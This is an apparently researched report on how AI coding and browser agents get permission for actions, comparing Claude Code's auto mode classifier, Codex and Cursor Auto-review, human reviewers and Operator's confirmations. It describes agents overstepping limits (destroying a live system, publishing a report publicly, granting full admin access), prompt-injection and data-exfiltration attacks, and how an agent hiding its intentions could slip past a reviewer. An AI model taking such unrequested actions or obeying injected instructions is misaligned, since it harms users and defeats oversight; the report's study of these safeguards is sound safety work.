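[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, this gives 9.4% to 29.7%. The true rate for actions like these could be one in eleven or nearly one in three. (The 6.6% for the fast stage doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

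The interval allows only for chance, and the way Anthropic chose the actions could add to the error. The collection leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a model to catch. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast stage and to decide what the classifier should see, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as deleting something, changing infrastructure or overwriting the shared history of the code, but had interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording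 the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Such errors fit the argument by Wang and colleagues that some of the necessary information is known only to the user. These cases can be hard to judge. Grigorev had agreed to `terraform destroy`, so a reviewer looking for consent would have found it. The evidence that the command now covered the live system was in files and command output, which auto mode's classifier doesn't receive.

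Wrongful blocks do little harm by comparison, since the agent usually finds another way. If errors were independent, a wrongful-block rate of 0.4% would give a session with 100 reviewed actions about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic later reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block of some kind.

Filtering also makes any request that reaches a person more likely to be dangerous. If 2 in 1,000 actions are dangerous, as in the earlier example, then at the March rates the classifier would block about 1.7 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. Nearly 30% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% of all actions. The research on rare threats suggests that people would be more attentive to such requests, although auto mode refers few blocked actions to a person.

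### What outsiders found

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, reported a much worse result. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests for work on servers and software deployment. Each request made the goal clear but left open which things the agent should touch, how far the effects might spread or how risky the job was. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

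Part of the gap arose because 36.8% of the changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier never saw. Of the 160 changes it did review, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions hardly separated the two on these tasks.

According to the paper, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test used deliberately ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. The result is consistent with Anthropic's account of the typical miss, since consent is hardest to judge when a request is ambiguous. The exemption for edits also seems to have lasted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which ran a later version of Claude Code with a different classifier model, notes that permitted file operations in the working folder still skipped review.

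Anthropic also invited Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed some of the successful ones to Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. The classifier also improved on the unseen set, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

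The percentages come from Anthropic, which warned against applying them to real traffic because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agents would do unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) focuses on open design questions, including what it means for a user to authorise an action when a task runs for hours or days.

Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the same models, which would be two successes if each of the three faced all 720 attempts. Because so few attacks succeeded without the classifier, the test is good evidence that these models resisted the attacks but almost no evidence of what the classifier added.

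The comparison is clearer for Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% under Auto-review, Codex's counterpart to auto mode, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without either company's browser safeguards. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

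An attack could still work even though none succeeded in 720 attempts. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the researcher Rehberger demonstrated attacks on 26 August 2026 that succeeded in three or four of five runs against one of the models tested.

### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released its version a month after auto mode, and Cursor followed in May. Both rely on the sandbox first and use the second model mainly for actions that can't run inside it.

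| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex | Auto-review in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 24 March 2026 | April 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| What runs without review | Read-only tools, actions under narrow allow rules, edits inside the project | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules permit | Allowlisted calls, and shell commands that can run in the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results | The call, the current request and the user's custom instructions; it can also read files |
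| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch | GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly, at launch | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude 4.5 Haiku in reserve (October 2026) |
| When the person is involved | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | When the agent stops to ask; the turn ends after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | When the agent still wants to carry out a blocked action |

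*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the sandbox and the reviewer divide the work, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

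The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, slightly more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approved. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code or leak data. The refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data were included, but Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

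These rates look better than auto mode's 83% catch rate in March, but OpenAI wrote its overeager cases for the test, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions. Neither company has shown how its reviewer performs on the other's cases.

The companies disagree about how much information a reviewer should receive. OpenAI includes the results of tool calls, which can show, for instance, which database the agent is connected to. But any hostile text in those results also reaches the reviewer. Anthropic has since moved partway toward OpenAI's approach. Its classifier now receives information about whether a push is going to a public or private repository and which uncommitted work a command might discard.

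Cursor's classifier can open files, so it can read a script before the agent runs it. This addresses the `npm test` problem more directly than judging the command's text, if the small model interprets the script correctly. Cursor warns in its documentation that the classifier can err in both directions but gives no error rates.

Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives approval fatigue as the reason for Cursor's design. Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode a week before the release. New users who want to approve every action must now choose Allowlist and leave the list empty, the setting that confused a user in 2025.

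In some cases, the user's approval is no longer enough for an action to go ahead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says a Codex user can override a refusal for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may refuse again. Anthropic later instructed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action taken has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

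### A reviewer that is right most of the time

Willison objected on the day auto mode appeared. He remained "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI", because they are non-deterministic and may block an action once but allow the same kind of action the next time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

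The weakness grows with use. If a reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* such actions gets through is

1 − 0.83^*k*.

With four dangerous actions, the figure is already 53%. A reviewer like this makes accidents less frequent, but a company with thousands of sessions should still expect some. A correctly built sandbox blocks a forbidden connection every time, but it also allows every harmful action that its rules permit.

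Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier is a guarantee. Its answer in March was that 17% has to be compared with what the user would otherwise do. For someone who runs Claude Code in bypass mode, where nothing is checked, catching most overeager actions is a large improvement. For someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic built it for the first group, and for work in which the second group's extra safety isn't worth the interruptions. (In August it would compare auto mode with ordinary users answering prompts instead.)

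This reply is sound for people who had already turned the prompts off. It is weaker as an answer to Willison, because he was comparing auto mode with a sandbox. Anthropic's later account, *How we contain Claude across products*, supports his point. It acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss something, and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

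People who found a sandbox too much trouble to configure may use auto mode instead, whatever the documentation recommends. The classifier is then the main protection for everything the agent can reach.

By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and he decided to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

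## August to December 2026: people are tested as reviewers, and asking stops being the default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it knew how often the classifier (the second model that allows or blocks actions) made mistakes, but not how often people did when reviewing actions. It couldn't get that figure from the older research on warnings. Anthropic published a figure for people on 7 August 2026, in the post that announced auto mode as Claude Code's new default.

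### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the one the agent had proposed, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

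The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed 6 that the testers refused. These figures imply that the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands (143 − 6, or 937 − 800).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
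| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had required both the person and the classifier to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so having the person answer every prompt would have added 0.6 percentage points.

The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some of the planted commands were presumably harder for both people and models to recognise.

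A person who can overrule the classifier could do more harm than good. If the testers had made the final decision on every block, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that the classifier blocked and the testers also refused would have been stopped. Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after repeated blocks. A user who knows that the classifier has just blocked the agent three times will probably read more carefully than these testers did, but the experiment didn't test that.

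The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If it didn't, the testers who saw many prompts may already have differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

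But even early in the session, the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue from the session itself can't be the main explanation. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes", not understood the commands, or not cared much about the outcome, and a shorter session wouldn't help with any of these.

### Would people do better in their own work?

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and older laboratory studies of security warnings suggest that this makes people less careful. Claude Code's users are protecting their own files, so they would probably catch more problems unless they were rushing to meet a deadline.

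It's unclear how well the testers understood what they were reading. They are described as "professional testers" in the post but as "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart, which Willison preserved. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one person in seven is reliably careful, or that everyone has a one in seven chance of noticing. In the first case, a company could look for careful reviewers and give them the job.

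The choice of commands favored the classifier. A clearly dangerous command is wrong no matter who requested it, so a reviewer can judge it without knowing what the user wanted. Other mistakes can be recognized only by knowing what the user wanted, and the classifier had missed more of these in earlier tests. Users have an advantage in catching them because they know what they meant, but the testers lacked this advantage because the study assigned their tasks.

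A catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused in this experiment, or how many the classifier would have blocked. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in the March test on ordinary actions, but Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

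Anthropic sells the product, chose the commands and used the result to support its own announcement. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give their number. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's 89% is based on much less evidence than 1,053 separate cases would provide.

All this makes the exact figures doubtful, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if the testers' catch rate were three times as high in real work, it would be 41%, less than half the classifier's. Ordinary reviewers probably do miss most of the obviously dangerous commands in a stream of prompts. It is still unclear whether users who are working on their own projects, and know what they intend, do worse than the classifier at catching less obvious mistakes.

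### Harm in real sessions

For its second comparison, Anthropic used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allowed the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

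At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level.

The rates of serious unrequested harm, 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.4% for auto sessions, are shares of flagged sessions only, so the two groups may compare differently across all sessions. For example, if Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 263 of every 10,000 auto sessions, about 6 of every 10,000 sessions in each group would contain such harm. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions in each group.

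Auto mode was optional at the time, so users' choice of mode could also have biased the comparison. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their most dangerous work in Manual mode, where a mistake was more likely to be serious. But people used auto mode for longer tasks, which gave the agent more opportunities to do damage, so the bias could have gone either way.

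It's also uncertain whether a person approved the harmful actions in the manual sessions. Some may have run under broad allow rules, which auto mode ignores, so part of the difference may come from those rules rather than from careless approvals. That would still be a reason to prefer auto mode over Manual mode as people use it, but weaker evidence about human review.

The grading may also make the 2.4% too low. The classifier's typical mistake is to infer consent that the user didn't give. If the grading model tended to make the same mistake, it would count some of the harm the classifier missed as requested by the user and leave it out of the 2.4%. An independent check by people on a sample of the sessions would show how much this matters, but Anthropic's post doesn't mention one.

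Anthropic added three examples from its own staff's use in which the classifier stopped the agent. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of computing work on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to grant a role with full administrative control. A tired person could easily approve that last command, because the user had asked the agent to grant access.

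### People who write their own rules

Instead of approving each action or using auto mode, a user could decide in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with per-action approval and automated review. The 113 participants, recruited in August, didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

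One group answered a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Mean time spent |
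|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group that wrote them blocked unrequested actions 20.1 percentage points less often than the group that was asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the second group was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

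The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most unrequested actions led to prompts, and they approved 133 of those 199 prompts. Rules allowed only 15 unrequested actions outright. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping any useful work, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and deciding later may have seemed more cautious.

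The second group's results are more relevant to auto mode. The model referred all 7 unrequested actions to the participants, along with 3 that the tasks required. The participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 actions, so filtering out the routine requests didn't make people noticeably more selective about the rest. If the model had refused the 10 actions it referred, it would have stopped every unrequested action, but it would also have blocked a taxi booking and two harmless deletions.

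Some of those approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which few travellers would mind. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant was happy with it. But in the third group, participants approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that matched something they had said the assistant should never do.

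The participants felt in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least. They worked with a fictional inbox for about 11 minutes, so the study can't show how they would treat their own money. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar for the first 94 participants alone. Because the three arrangements differed in several ways, the study can't isolate the effect of having people write their own rules.

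### Prompts that show consequences

Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when the prompt shows more information. Their 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half of the requests were malicious, and some of those looked harmless to anyone who didn't know about the agent's earlier steps.

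Each of four groups of 20 saw a different prompt. The fullest one quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. It didn't indicate whether the action broke the restriction. The third prompt contained the same facts in chronological order.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
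|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell further when the facts were organised around the consequence, but the adjusted difference was −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to +3.8), so organising them this way may have had no effect. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the facts were organised this way.

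Hossain and colleagues also used the system that traces where each file came from as a gate that blocked actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two small models, the number of runs in which a harmful action went through fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths. In a separate test, the best prompt reduced unsafe approvals by a little over half compared with the plainest. The gate depends on a complete record of what the agent did, and it blocked many more legitimate tasks when part of the record was missing.

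### Would better prompts restore the person's value?

The November results are the best evidence that people's judgement is of some use. People refused 45% of the malicious requests when they were shown little about them and 76% when they were shown the consequences. Both rates are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the danger came only once per session in that experiment, compared with every second request in this one. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

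Time is a more practical limit. Anthropic estimates that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of approval decisions daily. At 33 seconds each, reading 50 prompts takes 28 minutes a day, and reading 200 takes almost two hours. Prompts work only if people read them, and someone with 200 to answer will look for a way to avoid reading them.

The fullest prompt also made people refuse more harmless requests. If 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, people who kept up the rates from the November study would stop 1.5 of the 2 and also refuse about 142 harmless ones. The classifier, at its March rates, would refuse about 4 harmless ones. In practice, people would soon notice that nearly every request was harmless and refuse fewer, including fewer of the dangerous ones.

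Better prompts therefore make most sense after a filter. If the classifier blocked about six actions in 1,000 and a person reviewed only those, with the consequences on the screen, the review would take about three minutes. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the system decides the clear cases and sends a person those for which it lacks evidence. Reviewers may still approve actions they should reject, since people in Yan's second group approved nearly half the unrequested actions that the model had picked out for them. But those participants saw only a description of the action, without the user's original request or the steps that had led to the action.

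No published experiment has tested people in their own work with both a filter that leaves only a few requests and a prompt that shows the effects of each one. Such a test would show whether human review still adds anything. The six commands that only the testers caught don't answer that question, because the testers were responding to ordinary prompts in a project that wasn't theirs.

### Auto mode becomes the starting mode

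On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the experiment, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the extra computation that the classifier uses.

People who had set another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Administrators could fix the starting mode for their organisation or turn auto mode off. Everyone else received a notice and could press Shift+Tab to return to Manual mode. Leaving auto mode this way is much easier than turning off the prompts in Windows Vista was, but most people who never changed the old default will probably not change the new one either.

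Besides safety, Anthropic pointed out that auto mode lets the agent work for hours without waiting for approval. Among business customers who adopted it, users submitted about 25% more pull requests. That figure has the same weakness as the production comparison, because the people who took up auto mode may have been more active to begin with.

Auto mode stayed optional on Enterprise plans, through the API and on other companies' cloud services, which gave administrators at large organisations more time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make it the default there within a month, but this took longer than planned. According to the 23 September copy of Anthropic's documentation, those sessions still started in Manual mode.

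By 2 December, Anthropic described auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in general, starting with Claude Code version 2.1.283. Its release notes mention a later version, 2.1.305, on 21 October, so the wider default probably arrived in the four weeks before that date. Anthropic's documentation now recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

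In the same months, Anthropic replaced several of the remaining permission prompts with refusals. On 22 October, Claude Code's desktop and VS Code versions began refusing dangerous deletions in bypass mode instead of asking about them, with a hint on how to rewrite the command, "so unattended sessions keep going". On 3 November, Claude Code started to ask before a web or shell action sent the user's email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic limited this check to one kind of shell command and made it refuse without asking, because scheduled jobs had been stopping at the prompt. A new setting turns every permission prompt into a refusal, after which the agent carries on.

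Since 9 November, mods (add-ons that change how Claude Code behaves) can call tools without asking the user, even where the user has written a rule that requires it. Rules that forbid an action still apply. In auto mode, mods that the agent writes itself now also switch on without asking.

### Reactions

In a newsletter, the consultant and trainer Hightower (2026) argues that auto mode is safer, and that anyone who has tried to decipher an eight-line shell command before approving it will understand why. Hightower also warns that responsibility has moved to the rules and limits around the agent, which most teams haven't adapted.

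Customers were positive too, although Anthropic chose which ones to present. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Martin Emde, a software engineer at Gusto, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* that his company had removed the repeated prompts "without compromising safety", but he gave no figures for incidents before and after the change.

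Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, was more cautious, though he had used auto mode for everything since June. He had switched it on himself, knew what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. He pointed out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. This is a fair objection to how Anthropic used its evidence. The company showed that auto mode does better than the average person clicking through prompts, but the new default also covers careful users who haven't heard about the change.

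In its announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The 13.6% catch rate comes from testers in an exercise. A person who checks one infrastructure change, knows which database is live and expects trouble is much better placed to catch a problem than a tester at the fiftieth prompt.

Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have run, but he was more worried about prompt injection. He had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026. When Anthropic's Cat Wu told him in an interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", he answered with an example. A malicious package could include instructions to download some model files before running the tests, and the download program could send the user's data to a stranger. He couldn't see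 how any version of auto mode would stop that. A person asked to approve the command would hardly do better, because it looks like ordinary preparation for a test.

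## 2024 to 2026: agents that use a browser or a desktop

Users can read a shell command before approving it, but a browser or desktop agent's tool calls are clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, and a click may be recorded only as a position on the screen. The same click can add shoes to a basket on one page and pay for them on the next, so a user could learn almost nothing from an approval prompt that showed only the tool call.

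Asking people to approve every step would also be impractical. In two demonstrations, OpenAI's first browser agent took 152 steps to complete a grammar quiz and 146 to work out the refund on a cancelled order, according to Sherwood News.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. A programmer can restore an edited file from a saved version, but a payment, a sent message or a submitted form takes effect on someone else's computer. Many users of browser agents aren't specialists and can't tell what will happen to information typed into a page. The companies built their confirmations around questions these users can answer, such as whether they want to buy a particular pair of shoes.

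### Operator: the model decides when to ask

Anthropic released computer use in October 2024 as a tool for developers and advised them to have a person confirm decisions with real-world consequences. A program built on the tool asked for confirmation only if its developer had followed that advice.

OpenAI built confirmations into Operator itself. The agent worked in a browser on a remote machine and was first released as a research preview to a limited group of users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. For example, Operator could search for shoes without confirmation but needed the user's confirmation to buy them.

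The rule appears in *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a copy of the instructions the model received before each user's request. The model had to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message. It was told not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a basket. Willison (2025) credited the researcher Rehberger with obtaining the text and noted that Operator "asks users for confirmation a lot".

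One question could therefore cover dozens of clicks. In the launch video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*, Operator found no restaurant table for 7 pm, offered one for 7:45 and asked before booking it. A presenter said the user could have been doing other things in the meantime.

Operator also handed the browser to the user when a site needed a password or payment details, and took no screenshots while the user typed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator research preview*. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications. On sensitive sites such as email, "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. This required the user to stay on the loop, although software that detects activity can't tell whether anyone is paying attention.

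Claude Code's software enforces permission prompts independently of the model, whereas Operator asked for confirmation only when its model generated a message requesting it. This design made sense because software that receives only a click's position can't easily distinguish "add to basket" from "buy now", but a model that processes the page's contents usually can.

The same model does the work, judges whether the work needs approval and describes it to the user. If it mistakes the final step for an intermediate one, it won't ask for approval. Futurism reported that one early user complained that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to".

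An attacker can also exploit the distinction between steps by doing the damage in one that looks intermediate. Willison describes an attack by Rehberger in which Operator opened the user's logged-in account on the forum Hacker News, copied the private email address and leaked it through a text box. A web page can transmit text as it is typed, before anyone presses a submit button.

OpenAI also used safeguards that didn't rely on the agent's judgement. It blocked some websites, and a separate monitor examined screenshots and paused the agent if it detected suspicious activity. OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the main defence against prompt injection when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025. Without the monitor, the new model was still susceptible to 20% of the test attacks, compared with 23% for the old one.

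### How often the agents asked

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator's model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

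OpenAI then measured confirmation recall, which is how often the agent asked for confirmation when it was required. In July 2025, OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, and also published new figures for both versions of Operator.

| Agent | Test | Recall reported at release | Recall reported in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o, January 2025 | 607 tasks in 20 categories | 92% | 90.8% |
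| Operator with o3, May 2025 | Same test | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Size unconfirmed | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | New version of the test | Unconfirmed | Not yet released |

These results show no clear improvement during 2025. If each of the 607 tasks counted equally, the 95% interval around the first result would be about 90% to 94%. The drop in both Operator scores by July is also about as large as the difference between the two models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes 91.0% as an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation.

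ChatGPT agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions, such as those on shared documents, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI did not report how many cases these rates are based on, and an agent that misses one confirmation in a hundred could still score 100% on a small test.

Recall also doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be almost unusable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) treats excessive asking as a fault, including "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a group of tests for deceptive behaviour. These tests used general ChatGPT conversations rather than computer use.

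Nor does recall measure whether the user notices the mistake. OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Suppose the agent asks about a share *a* of its harmful mistakes, and the user catches a share *C* of the ones it asks about. Confirmations then prevent

*a* × *C*

of the mistakes. With *a* at 0.92, preventing 90% would require users to catch about 98% of the mistakes put in front of them. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, confirmations would prevent only about 13%. At the 76% that Hossain and colleagues measured with their fullest prompt, they would prevent about 70%.

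Operator's users would probably be better at catching mistakes than Anthropic's testers, because they chose the task and saw fewer questions. For example, someone who wanted noodles may well notice if the agent is about to order a pizza. Even so, 98% is a lot to expect, and OpenAI's 90% probably depends more on how often the agent asked than on how often people stopped a mistake.

### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

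ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a terminal and could connect to services such as Gmail. OpenAI told users in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that "you're always in control". The agent asked permission before consequential actions, required users to supervise tasks such as sending emails, and refused to make bank transfers. Watch mode now stayed on for the rest of a task once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email account.

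AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the agent could sometimes continue if the user didn't answer a request for feedback, but needed the user's input for actions such as checking out a shopping basket. Users could also schedule a completed task to repeat, for example every Monday morning, when they might not be available to answer questions. OpenAI said at launch that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

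The confirmation rules were one of several defences against instructions planted in a page. In one set of tests, run without the monitors and confirmations, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it elsewhere through the visual browser. ChatGPT agent's model resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. The results show why it is risky to let a model decide whether to consult the user when an attacker is trying to mislead that model.

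Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, gave users a more explicit choice between having Claude ask before acting and letting it act without asking. Coding agents had offered a similar choice since Auto-GPT, but Claude's actions in the browser can affect websites where the user may already be logged in.

Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It then trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow two sets of written instructions, OpenAI's own policy for high-risk actions and a policy that developers could customise. OpenAI could now correct its policy quickly, without retraining the model. Developers could adjust when their products required confirmation, but OpenAI did not yet let ordinary users set their own policy.

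The model still had to recognise when the rules applied. Moving a policy from training into written instructions makes it easier to change, but software still doesn't enforce it. A developer who asks for fewer confirmations also makes that choice for users who may never read the policy.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. ChatGPT Work can use a remote "cloud browser". OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to approve access to a website if ChatGPT asks, sign in through a secure form and review any requests for confirmation. Another OpenAI version of these instructions limited the browser to public sites that required no sign-in or payment.

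The sign-in form arrived on 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI says the model never sees the password, so the user still handles this step. But the browser stays signed in afterwards, and one sign-in can give the agent access for later tasks. Operator had also kept people logged in between sessions by default, which made Willison nervous because they could easily forget to clear the saved login.

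ChatGPT can also click and type on the user's own computer, in the apps and websites that the user allows, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Allowing a website has some of the weaknesses of a broad allow rule. For example, an agent with access to an email account can read, send and delete messages, so the user still depends on it to ask before taking serious steps.

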